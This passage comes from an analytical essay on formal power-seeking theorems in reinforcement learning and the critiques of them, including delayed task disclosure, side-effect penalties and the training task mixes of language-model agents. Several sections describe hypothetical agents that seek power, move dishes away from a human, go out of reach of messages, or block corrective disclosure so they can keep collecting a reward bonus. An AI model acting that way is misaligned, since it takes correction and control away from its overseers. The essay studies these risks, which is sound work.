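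Turner and colleagues expect theorem 6.13 to be useful mainly in environments with a regular layout. For example, if an agent can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes divide into three matching sets, one for each room. The theorems don't rank two sets of options when neither contains a copy of the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds a similar gap in a more general setting. In many situations, the agent's options can't be ranked by any notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal, so the tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

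All of these results also assume a finite environment whose current state the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues write that most real tasks are only partially observable, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli list full observability among the assumptions that the real world doesn't meet. They also list the assumption that agents are optimal, which they set out to replace in their work on retargetable decisions.

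The step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggest that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. Thorstad objects that even a proof that agents avoid shutdown wouldn't establish this step. An agent that stays switched on to protect whales also keeps its options open, and the theorems don't specify what agents want to do with their options.

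He also shows that the theorem's predictions depend heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, then counting states is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown relies on the same kind of count.

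The mathematics is correct in both versions of the environment. But many of the permutations that make Dreamland attractive give a high reward to one sheep-counting state and a low reward to another just like it, and few people would set an agent such a task.

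## Whose distribution: beliefs about goals, counts of goals or frequencies of tasks

Turner and colleagues introduced the distribution D to describe an observer's beliefs about which goal an agent has, though it could also describe how often people set a task. When they say "most", they use a second set of weights, which counts every permuted goal equally. The argument about varied training requires a third set, how often a training program draws each task, and each of the three depends on different evidence.

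### An observer's beliefs

Turner and colleagues mention two situations in which an observer would need beliefs about an agent's reward function. In the first, a developer is about to deploy a system in a known environment but doesn't know the exact form of its reward, for example because the system generates some of that reward itself, as a curious agent does. In the second, someone is reasoning about future agents whose details nobody knows yet.

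The theorems then concern the observer's confidence. Suppose she thinks the delivery robot is equally likely to want any of the three rooms. At γ = 0.9, she should be two-thirds confident that turning right is optimal for it. If she knows that the robot acts optimally and then sees it turn left, she should conclude that it wants the storeroom. This changes her D without changing the robot. Learning who built the robot, and for what purpose, would do the same.

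Thorstad instead attributes these beliefs to the agent, writing that "agents have some credences c over possible reward functions". POWER doesn't fit such an agent, because it is defined for agents that know their goal before they act. Thorstad's main objections don't depend on this detail, but it shows how easily a reader can attribute the observer's uncertainty, which D represents, to the agent.

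### A count of permuted goals

The count behind "most" covers all the reward functions, or distributions, that result from permuting one of them. It isn't about any particular agent, so learning more about an agent can't change it. It changes only if someone describes the environment differently, for example by adding a room or dividing one state into several.

Whether the count predicts anything depends on how likely each permutation is, and Turner and colleagues allow in a footnote that some may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. In their discussion, they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage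 harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how designers make mistakes, and the theorems don't model designers.

### Frequencies of training tasks

On the third reading, D describes a training set, and anyone with access to the program that draws the tasks can look up its weights. The POWER of a state is the average reward that an optimal policy could collect from there, with each task weighted by how often the program draws it. The probability that an action is optimal is the share of episodes in which it is the best choice.

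The word "most" is less useful here. Suppose the program draws the storeroom task 90% of the time and the other two tasks 5% each. Permuting the three rooms gives three possible mixtures, depending on which room gets the 90%. The right turn is optimal in 95% of episodes under two of them and in 10% under the third, so it is usually optimal under most of the mixtures. But the developer is using the third mixture. The other two are training sets that someone could have made by attaching the same frequencies to different rooms.

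Someone who knew that one room gets 90% of the deliveries, but not which one, could reasonably give the three mixtures equal weight. Her probability that the right turn is optimal in a given episode would be (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.10)/3, or two thirds. The developer's probability should be 10%, because the developer knows the frequencies.

### An ensemble of agents

Critics have objected that the theorems describe a collection of agents. If you picked reward functions at random and built an optimal agent for each, most of those agents would keep their options open. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, so the result doesn't show what any particular trained agent will do.

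An example from online discussion of the theorems is a game that lasts up to T steps, where an agent can quit or continue at each step. There are T reward functions, one for each step. Each gives a reward of 1 for quitting at its step and 0 for quitting at any other, with no discounting. Suppose T is 1,000,000 and the game has reached step 436. For 999,564 of the reward functions, the rewarded step is still to come, so continuing is better. For 435, it has already passed, and the agent can no longer gain anything. Quitting now is strictly better for only one.

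A developer who wants an agent that stops at step 436 can train it with the one reward function that rewards stopping there. The 999,564 others have no effect on training, because the program never draws them. The task may still be hard to learn, since the agent gets no reward until it happens to quit at the right step. If an untrained agent quits with probability 1/436 at each step, it will quit at exactly step 436 about once in 1,200 episodes, which gives the training program some successes to reinforce. That rate is the same whether the game can last a thousand steps or a billion.

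The count could matter if the developer made a mistake. If the reward ended up at a random wrong step, that step would almost certainly be later than 436, and the agent would play on for too long. But a developer who miscounts by one will put the reward at step 435, which is too early, or at step 437. To predict the effect of mistakes, we need to know which mistakes people tend to make, which we can't learn by counting the possible mistakes in each direction.

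### Thorstad on designers and luck

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar objection, which he calls designer neutrality. We want to know what will happen given the choices that human designers make, but a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they need to use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but he thinks that claim needs a separate argument.

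Designer neutrality is one of five challenges in that paper. Two others are early versions of his objections about shutdown and Dreamland. Those objections limit what the theorems imply, however D is interpreted.

Thorstad's fourth challenge, the "wise fool" problem, is that the models treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but represent them with simple reinforcement learning. This seems a weak objection to Turner and colleagues, because their results don't depend on how an agent works out the optimal policy or how much reasoning that takes. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever a trained system optimises internally, because the two may differ.

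The last challenge is that the models leave out moral understanding and motivation. A reward function can include a large penalty for harming people, but permuting the rewards moves that penalty to some unrelated state, and the count weights both versions equally. Like the question of designer neutrality, this challenge depends on whether the permuted versions should get equal weight.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad suggests how the count could support a prediction about real agents. Most permutations of an agent's values favour avoiding shutdown, and if slightly different training could easily have produced one of those, an agent that accepts shutdown would have to be lucky. He doubts that values arise this way. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first man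 could easily have become the second. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

The example assumes a successful upbringing. An agent trained on a badly chosen reward might easily end up with bad values, and Thorstad allows that both training and moral learning may be imperfect. His argument shows that the number of bad alternatives isn't evidence of how likely they are, but it doesn't establish that trained agents will be safe.

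### Randomly drawn desires

A count of goals becomes a probability if an observer knows so little about an agent that every permutation of its utility function seems equally likely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds this into his definition of a random agent in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent maximises the expected value of some utility function over final outcomes. An observer who knows nothing about that function should treat all its permutations as equally likely, rule out no range of utility functions in advance, and give probability zero to the agent liking all outcomes equally.

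Tarsney equates power with the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the first position with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. These results need no assumptions about discounted rewards or repeated visits to states, so they are more general than those of Turner and colleagues.

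However, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them and face an equal chance of each of the other nine. In position B, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 has an expected value of 1 in A and about 0.92 in B. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 has an expected value of about 0.11 in A and 0.25 in B. Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". His assumptions about random agents don't determine which kind is more common, or therefore which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

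The idea that most agents would seek power predicts more when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that has it can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would attract almost any agent he considers, unless gaining it has very large downsides or the agent already expects to do very well without it. The idea predicts much less in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and can rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life. He says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI agents will be random or close to it.

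Another philosopher, Gallow, reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He counts an act as convergent if Sia is more likely than 1 in n to choose it from n options. Even by this low standard, he finds biases only towards leaving less to chance, preserving her current desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, which are the other items on Bostrom's list.

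The second and third biases sound like parts of the usual argument about power. The first and third can conflict, because a choice that leads to more choices later can also leave more to chance. When a commenter gave an example, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in it.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the value of having something from the case for pursuing it. POWER roughly matches the value of having it. The probability that an action is optimal roughly matches the case for pursuing it, and also takes into account what the agent gives up.

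Critics have objected that Gallow's decision problems contain nothing like gathering resources, so they could hardly reveal a bias towards it. They also reject his assumption that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another, since a real agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow agrees that the distribution is the natural thing to object to, but he asks which one he should use instead. That is a fair question, since his critics know nothing about the agent either. He grants the random draw only for the sake of argument, and he thinks it is fair to worry that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to do it.

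### Giving simple goals more weight

One answer to Gallow's question is that simpler goals should count for more. A reward function for reaching the storeroom takes one line to describe, while one that assigns unrelated numbers to a million states needs a very long list. If agents are more likely to have goals with short descriptions, perhaps most of the permutations in an orbit should get almost no weight. Tarsney's random agents can't have a bias toward simple goals, because he requires all permutations to be equally likely.

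The usual reply is that power-seeking goals can't be much more complicated than the alternatives. Let K(R) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a reward function R, and give R a weight proportional to 2^(−K(R)), so that each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose R favours the smaller of two sets of options, and φ is a swap of states that turns every such R into a reward function favouring the larger set. One way to compute the swapped function is to compute R and then apply φ. Therefore

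K(φ·R) ≤ K(R) + c,

where c is the number of extra bits needed to describe and apply the swap. The swapped function has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of R. Since no two functions turn into the same one, adding up the weights gives

P(larger set is better) ≥ 2^(−c) × P(smaller set is better).

This shows that not all reasonably simple goals avoid power-seeking, but the bound is weak. If c is 10 bits, the inequality still holds when 99.9% of the weight belongs to goals that favour the smaller set. In a complicated environment, c can be much larger, because the program may need a description of the environment to find the right swap. An early version of the argument wrongly treated c as the same for every environment.

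The true probability could be far above the bound. Many different swaps may turn the same R into a power-seeking goal, and such goals can be described in other ways too, so their combined weight could be large. But there is no general proof of how large it is, and the weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Giving simpler goals more weight therefore doesn't determine how probable power-seeking is.

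### When the weights are task frequencies

Most of these disputes are about how to assign probabilities when we don't know an agent's goal, and they disappear if D is the training task distribution. The designers' choices are then part of D, so designer neutrality is no longer a problem. A task with a long description is still common if the training program draws it often. Gallow asks which distribution to use, and here it is the one the training program draws from.

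The developer can compare even Tarsney's two positions by counting tasks. Suppose all but one of the ten outcomes count as success in some tasks, and only one does in the others. If an agent knows its task before it chooses an outcome to rule out or make more likely, its average success is higher in A when more than five eighths of the tasks are of the first kind, and higher in B when fewer are.

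Dreamland is also less attractive to the agent if the training tasks give every sheep-counting state the same reward. The agent then gains nothing by moving between those states, so having a thousand of them is worth no more than having one. If no task rewards counting sheep at all, those states have zero POWER.

On this reading of D, the developer can look up how often each task occurs, but calculating POWER also requires knowing the best possible result on each task from each state, which is rarely feasible to compute in a large environment. The frequencies also don't determine what goals a network will learn from training, so Thorstad's and Gallow's question about what agents will pursue remains open.

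This reading also creates a new problem, because the theorems give every reward function its own optimal policy, while developers usually train one policy for all the tasks. In the stopping game, a single policy can do as well as a million separate ones if the agent learns at the start of each episode which step gives the reward. Suppose instead that the agent never finds out, each step has the same one-in-a-million chance of giving the reward, and γ is slightly below 1. Waiting then only makes the reward worth less, so the best single policy is to quit at the first step, although continuing is optimal in 999,999 of the million tasks.

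## How the time at which the agent learns its task changes the prediction

In many real assignments, the agent has to act before it knows exactly what people will want from it, but it learns this later. These cases fall between the two versions of the stopping game, in which the agent either knows its task from the start or never finds out. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli give two examples. An Uber driver without a passenger waits within easy reach of many likely customers, and an empty restaurant prepares for a range of orders before anyone has placed one.

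They model such cases as a delayed specification game between a human and an AI assistant. Both want to do well on the same reward function R, which is drawn from a distribution D, but at first only the human knows R. The assistant knows D and can see the state of the environment. At each step, the human either does nothing or reveals R in full, and neither choice changes the environment. The disclosure time, when the human reveals R, is random and doesn't depend on anything the assistant has done. The assistant has no other way to learn about R.

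Once the assistant knows R, the best it can do is follow an optimal policy for R. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call the assistant's behaviour before it learns R its prefix policy, and they work out which prefix policy earns the most reward on average.

### How POWER enters the agent's objective

Suppose disclosure comes at step t. The agent collects rewards in the states s₀, s₁, …, s_(t−1) without knowing R, and from s_t onward it earns the optimal value for R. Its discounted return is

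R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) R(s_(t−1)) + γ^t V*_R(s_t).

We now average this over D. The agent can't respond to R before step t, so R doesn't affect the probabilities of its possible paths up to that step. The average of R(s₀) is therefore R̄(s₀), where R̄ is the average reward function, and the same holds for the other early rewards. The last term becomes γ^t times the average optimal value V*_D(s_t).

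Rearranging the definition of POWER gives

V*_D(s) = R̄(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) × POWER_D(s, γ).

Substituting this into the last term, and multiplying everything by (1 − γ), gives theorem 2.7:

average return = E[ (1 − γ) × (R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)) + γ^(t+1) × POWER_D(s_t, γ) ].

The outer average covers the random disclosure time and any randomness in the environment. The first part is the reward the agent gets up to disclosure under the average reward function. The second part is the agent's POWER in the state where it learns its task, discounted for the wait. POWER appears because it measures how well the agent will do on average once it knows its task, not because the agent is rewarded for POWER itself.

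If D is the training task distribution, the left-hand side is the average return that training is meant to raise when one policy runs on many tasks and learns which task it has partway through. A single agent's objective then contains the same average over tasks that defines POWER. Thorstad's reading of D as the agent's own credences fits this agent, although it didn't fit the 2021 theorems.

Proposition 2.8 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the agent to maximise only expected discounted POWER at disclosure. The first is that R̄ is the same in every state, as it is when rewards are independent and identically distributed. The second is that γ = 1, because the rewards from a finite wait are then negligible compared with those from an infinite future. Conversely, if POWER is the same in every state, the agent should maximise only R̄. If γ = 1 and the agent can get from any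 state to any other, POWER is the same in every state, so every prefix policy is equally good.

Outside these special cases, the agent has to trade average reward against POWER. Suppose the delivery robot has three equally likely tasks, γ = 0.9, and it learns its task just after leaving the fork. If it turned left, it is already in the storeroom, which is the correct room for one of the three tasks, and its average return is 0.30. If it turned right, it is in the hall, from which it can complete two of the tasks, and its average return is 0.54, so it should always turn right.

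If the robot learns its task one step later, it must leave the hall before it knows which door it needs. The right turn is then worth only 0.27 and the left turn is still worth 0.30, so the robot should turn left every time. The relevant POWER is that of the state the robot will be in when it learns its task.

The prediction also depends on how often each task occurs. Let q be the storeroom's share of deliveries, with the rest split equally between the other two rooms. If the robot learns its task in the hall or the storeroom, the left turn is worth 0.9q and the right turn 0.81(1 − q), so it should turn right only if q is below about 47%. If nine in ten deliveries go to the storeroom, learning its task late gives the robot no reason to keep the other two rooms available.

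### A constant chance of disclosure

An agent that knew it would learn its task at step 10 could spend nine steps in states with little POWER, then move to one with more POWER by step 10. Its best action would depend on the time step as well as the state. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli avoid this by giving each step the same chance p of disclosure, starting with the first step after the agent begins. The average wait is then 1/p steps. They argue for using this distribution when only the average disclosure time is known, because it assumes the least beyond that average.

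It also simplifies the problem. However long the agent has waited, its expected remaining wait is the same, so it can follow one fixed rule. Theorem 2.9 shows that the best prefix policy is an optimal policy for an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward function

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V*_D(s, γ)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. It is lower than γ because at each step there is a one-in-ten chance that the prefix policy will not be needed any longer.

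Replacing V*_D with its expression in terms of POWER shows how much POWER counts:

R′(s) = R̄(s) + (pγ/(1 − γ)) × POWER_D(s, γ).

For γ = 0.99, the multiplier on POWER is 99p.

| Chance of disclosure per step | Average wait (steps) | Effective discount factor | Multiplier on POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.495 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.891 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.099 |

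An agent that expects to learn its task soon puts heavy weight on the POWER of the next few states. But it has little reason to start a long project to gain POWER, since the task will probably arrive before the project ends. At p = 0.1, anything 50 steps away is multiplied by about 0.003, compared with about 0.37 at p = 0.01. An agent that expects a longer wait has more reason to work toward distant POWER, but it also gives more weight to R̄ relative to POWER. For an agent with γ = 0.99, which looks roughly 100 steps ahead, the two weights are about equal when the average wait is also 100 steps. As γ approaches 1, the multiplier on POWER grows without limit for any fixed p, in line with proposition 2.8.

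### One fork, three predictions

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also consider the two extremes of disclosure time. As the expected disclosure time goes to infinity, the agent can do no better than maximise R̄. If disclosure comes at step 0, the agent never uses its prefix policy, so all prefix policies are equally good.

A hypothetical fork, not taken from any of the papers, makes these cases easier to compare. The left branch leads to one outcome. The right branch leads to a choice between two outcomes, but taking it subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The three outcomes have independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each task is one draw of all three. There is no discounting.

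First, suppose the agent knows the three values before it reaches the fork. This might happen if the policy receives a task identifier, which *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes as an option in its model of training a language-model agent. The agent goes right if the better of the two right-hand outcomes beats the left-hand one by more than 0.1. For a margin c between 0 and 1, the probability is 2/3 − c + c³/3, which is 56.7% at c = 0.1. In the other 43.3% of tasks, the agent gives up the extra option.

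If the agent learns the values only after the fork, the right branch is worth 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.567 on average and the left branch 0.5. It goes right every time. (The two 0.567s are almost a coincidence. One is a share of tasks and the other is an average value.)

An agent that never learns the values can't benefit from the second outcome. It values the right branch at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the left at 0.5, so it always goes left.

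The environment and the mixture of tasks are the same in all three cases. The agent that learns its task before the fork turns right in 56.7% of episodes, with an average result of 0.688. The agent that learns it after the fork turns right in every episode and averages 0.567, while the agent that never learns it never turns right and averages 0.5.

Changing the cost shows that later disclosure doesn't always mean more power-seeking.

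| Cost of going right | Learns task before the fork | Learns task after the fork | Never learns task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right in 66.7% of tasks | Always right | No preference |
| 0.1 | Right in 56.7% of tasks | Always right | Always left |
| 0.2 | Right in 46.9% of tasks | Always left | Always left |

The agent that learns its task after the fork always goes right if the penalty for doing so is below 1/6, and always goes left if it is above. This threshold is the difference between the POWER of two options and the POWER of one. The agent that learns its task first goes right only when the benefit in that task exceeds the penalty, so the share of tasks in which it goes right falls gradually as the penalty grows, and is still almost half at a penalty of 0.2. Learning the task late therefore makes the agent choose the same direction in every task, but whether that direction offers more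 options depends on the penalty.

### When the predictions point in opposite directions

With a penalty of 0.1, the agent that learns its task before the fork and the one that learns it afterward both favor going right. Their preferences differ in proposition B.1 of the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues. There, the agent that learns its task later prefers the action that leads to POWER 3/4 over the one that leads to 2/3, but the agent that already knows its task usually prefers the other action, because the higher-POWER action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

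A row of three rooms has the same numbers. From its starting position, the robot can enter room 1 or room 2. It can move from room 1 to room 2 and from room 2 to room 3, but it can never go back. It can stay in any room indefinitely. Room 1 gives access to all three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4. Room 2 gives access to two, so its POWER is 2/3.

A robot that knows its rewards before its first move should enter room 1 first only if room 1 is the best of the three. If room 2 or room 3 is better, going through room 1 takes an extra step. (Optimality at γ = 1 means optimality in the limit as γ approaches 1, so a single extra step still decides between two routes to the same place.) The informed robot therefore enters room 2 directly in two thirds of tasks. A robot that learns its rewards after its first move should always enter room 1, because the average reward is the same in every state and, by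 proposition 2.8, it then picks the state with more POWER.

Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by comparing the probability of being optimal to a median and POWER to a mean. The probability of being optimal depends on the share of reward functions for which a move is best, not on how much better it is. In the row of rooms, going straight to room 2 is the best first move for most reward functions, but it often saves only one step. Going to room 2 when room 1 is best permanently loses part of the reward. An agent that has to choose before it knows its task must take the size of the loss into account, so it prefers room 1.

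The number of tasks that favour an action therefore doesn't predict what an agent will do before it learns its task. Someone applying the theorems to a training set needs to know when the agent learns its task to choose between that number and POWER.

### Preserving options and gaining them

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli developed the delayed game to explain why an agent should avoid side effects, the unintended damage it does while pursuing its task. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room might break furniture on the way. If a later task could involve the furniture, a robot that doesn't yet know that task has a reason to leave the furniture intact.

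The same formula gives the agent a reason to acquire things. Theorem 2.7 contains the POWER of the state where the agent learns its task, but not the POWER it started with or would have had if it had done nothing. If an agent has two uniform options and is about to lose one, protecting it keeps POWER at 2/3 instead of 1/2, so it is worth 1/6. If the agent has one option and could obtain another, the same increase from 1/2 to 2/3 makes obtaining it worth 1/6 too. Both agents are maximising the same quantity, although people would call the first careful and the second power-seeking.

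Earlier work had already run into this problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward for being able to complete a hypothetical next task. The environment doesn't reset between the tasks, so the agent has to start the next one in whatever state it left behind. (With a reset, nothing it did on the first task could help or hinder it on the second.) Each possible next task pays 1 for reaching a particular goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. If the agent is N steps from a goal, that task is worth γ^N. At every step there is a chance of 1 − γ that the next task begins, so the extra reward in a state where the current task continues is

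β × (1 − γ) × average optimal value over the possible next tasks,

where β sets the importance of future tasks. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe this as approximately a special case of their theorem 2.9.

The extra reward discourages the agent from breaking a vase it might need later, but it can also encourage the agent to interfere with people. In a gridworld version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, a human eats a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. Eating the dish rules out every future task that involves it, so the agent moves the dish off the belt, even though this makes its route to the goal longer.

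Krakovna and colleagues show that a small share of future tasks can create this incentive. Suppose the world changes irreversibly from state x₀ to state x₁ if the agent does nothing, and the agent can prevent the change by acting. From x₀ it can still reach x₁ later. If a share F₀ of the future tasks requires x₀ and a share F₁ requires x₁, the agent has an incentive to interfere whenever F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁. At γ = 0.99, this holds if tasks that require x₀ are more than a hundredth as common as tasks that require x₁.

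Their remedy is to compare the agent's state with a baseline state, the one that would have resulted from a default course of action such as doing nothing. In a deterministic environment, the agent's credit for each future task is the smaller of the task's value from its own state and its value from the baseline state. The extra reward therefore falls if the agent loses an option that doing nothing would have left open, but doesn't rise if the agent gains one that doing nothing would have closed. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with this change, following the default course of action maximises the extra reward in deterministic environments, which removes the incentive to interfere.

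In their experiments, the agent without a baseline moved the sushi in every episode and the agent with one never did. Both agents avoided the side effects in a world with a vase, one with a box that the agent could push irretrievably into a corner, and one with two boxes and two coins. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state spared the vase but not the boxes, because the box tasks required some irreversible actions anyway, and after those, further irreversible actions did not reduce its reward. When neural networks estimated the future-task values, the agent with a baseline interfered with the sushi in about 5% of episodes and the agent without one in about 64%. Both caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest world, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

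The baseline is an addition to the problem that theorem 2.7 describes. An agent that will later face tasks involving the sushi does better on average if it saves the sushi, and a training program that only adds up task reward will favour this. If the designers want the agent to preserve its options without gaining new ones, they have to add that restriction to the reward or the training procedure.

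### Attainable utility preservation

A related method, attainable utility preservation, discourages both gains and losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which treats reward design as a repeated exchange in which designers write a reward function, watch the agent follow it and then correct their mistakes. Turner's thesis gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a badly written reward, where correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment.

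The method gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and subtracts a penalty from its main reward:

penalty = λ × average of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing) |.

Here Q_i(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for the i-th auxiliary reward function, "nothing" means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the agent receives a penalty for an action that makes an auxiliary task either harder or easier.

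Proposition 3.3 of the 2022 paper rewrites the objective of the delayed game in a similar-looking form. It subtracts from R̄ the average difference between the optimal value the agent would have had under a default policy and the value it has now (default minus current), multiplied by p/(1 − p). This multiplier takes the place of λ and equals 1/9 when p = 0.1. But the formula doesn't take the absolute value of the difference, so the agent earns a bonus for exceeding the default. The comparison with the default also lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't derived attainable utility preservation, or any other existing method, as a solution to their game.

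They did test whether it scores well by the game's standard. In a gridworld called Options, the shortest way to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in one called Damage, the agent risks bumping into a person who paces back and forth. One agent followed an optimal policy for reaching the goal. The other had the same main reward plus the penalty, which used 20 random auxiliary reward functions. For each of 1,000 random reward functions that neither agent had seen, the experimenters computed how well each agent would do if it learned that function after ten steps and then optimized it perfectly.

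| Environment | Penalised agent ahead | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 78% of reward functions | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 49% of reward functions | 1.22 | −0.03 |

With their discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 250, so the mean advantage is about 6% of the largest possible total in Options and about 0.5% in Damage. The authors write that they are unsure why the results in Damage are different. On the designers' intended reward function, which penalises the side effect, the penalised agent was ahead by 472 and 495 points. When the experimenters reversed that reward function, the agent was behind by only 2 and 20 points.

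The experiment supports the idea that leaving things intact helps with later tasks, at least in Options, but it is weaker evidence about seeking POWER. The random rewards have the same average in every state, so by proposition 2.8 the best agent for this test would have gone wherever POWER was highest at step 10 and ignored the goal, which neither agent did. Removing the absolute value from the penalty produced the same behaviour before disclosure in both worlds, even though the formula, as written, then penalises only increases in average optimal value and rewards decreases. These two small environments therefore can't distinguish an agent that preserves its options from one that merely avoids gaining more.

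Later work has changed both the penalty and what it protects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with general scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. Its method first limits harm to others, then lets the agent pursue its objective within that limit. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unwanted side effects in language-model agents by testing finished systems.

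### When the agent can affect disclosure

In the delayed game, the human reveals the task on a schedule that the agent can't change. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli call this assumption simplistic and warn that having an agent maximise its own POWER in an environment it shares with people may be a bad idea. The agent might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

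A small change to the fork with a cost of 0.1 shows how distance matters. Suppose a message with the task arrives after the fork, but on the right-hand branch it gets through only with probability r. If it does, the agent can choose the better of the two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average. If it doesn't, the agent has to guess, which is worth 1/2. The right branch is then worth

2r/3 + (1 − r)/2 − 0.1 = 0.4 + r/6.

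This is more than the 0.5 available on the left only if r is above 0.6. An agent that understood the situation would stay within reach unless the message was fairly likely to get through. POWER at the right-hand branch is 2/3 whatever r is, because it is calculated on the assumption that the agent will know its task. An agent built to maximise POWER would therefore go right even if no message could reach it there.

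An agent has a reason to prevent correction only if it differs from the agent in the game in a further way. An agent that is uncertain about R, and wants to do well on it, has no reason to block a truthful message if receiving it takes away no reward, since it could always ignore what it learned. But designers might instead give the agent the reward function R′ from theorem 2.9 as its permanent goal. Suppose p = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and the agent is waiting in a state with average reward 1/2 and POWER 2/3. Under R′ it receives 0.5 + 9.9 × 2/3 = 7.1 for every step it waits. Most of this is a bonus for being ready for a task that hasn't arrived. If disclosure would replace R′ with the real task and the agent can block the message, it can keep collecting the bonus indefinitely, even though the bonus made sense only because the task was going to arrive. Theorem 2.9 doesn't cover this agent, because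 its proof fixes the chance of disclosure at p whatever the agent does.

Agents can also learn their task earlier by asking people what they want. At the original fork with a cost of 0.1, learning the task before the choice rather than after it raises the average result from 0.567 to 0.688, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as about 0.12 to ask first. It would then go right in only 56.7% of tasks instead of all of them. But agents don't necessarily learn to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested its trained agents on new tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the variants had learned to ask.

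## How actual training tasks compare with the assumed distribution

Varied tasks give a single agent a reason to keep its options open only if it finds out late which task it has, still has what it gained earlier, and earns reward for using those gains. Developers of language-model agents have published enough about their training to check both these conditions and the theorems' assumptions about rewards and environments.

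*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), gives an unusually detailed count, listing four groups of tasks that the agent practised with tools.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 59% |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | 29% |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% |
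| General tool use, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 5% |

These 85,267 tasks cover many subjects, but almost nine tenths of them ask the agent to find an answer or fix a program. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open-weight model, describes over 10,000 software environments built from thousands of code repositories in nine programming languages. It also describes thousands of command-line tasks, each with a written description, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system) and test scripts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a successor to DeepSeek-V3.2, likewise defines a task as a problem, an environment and a system for checking the result.

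Some published figures are much larger but aren't counts of tasks. kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, the platform used to train the model Kimi K3 as an agent, handles 1.5 million environment images. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on the model's technical report, reports 51 million sandboxes. A sandbox is a sealed-off machine for the agent to work in, and a single task can use many.

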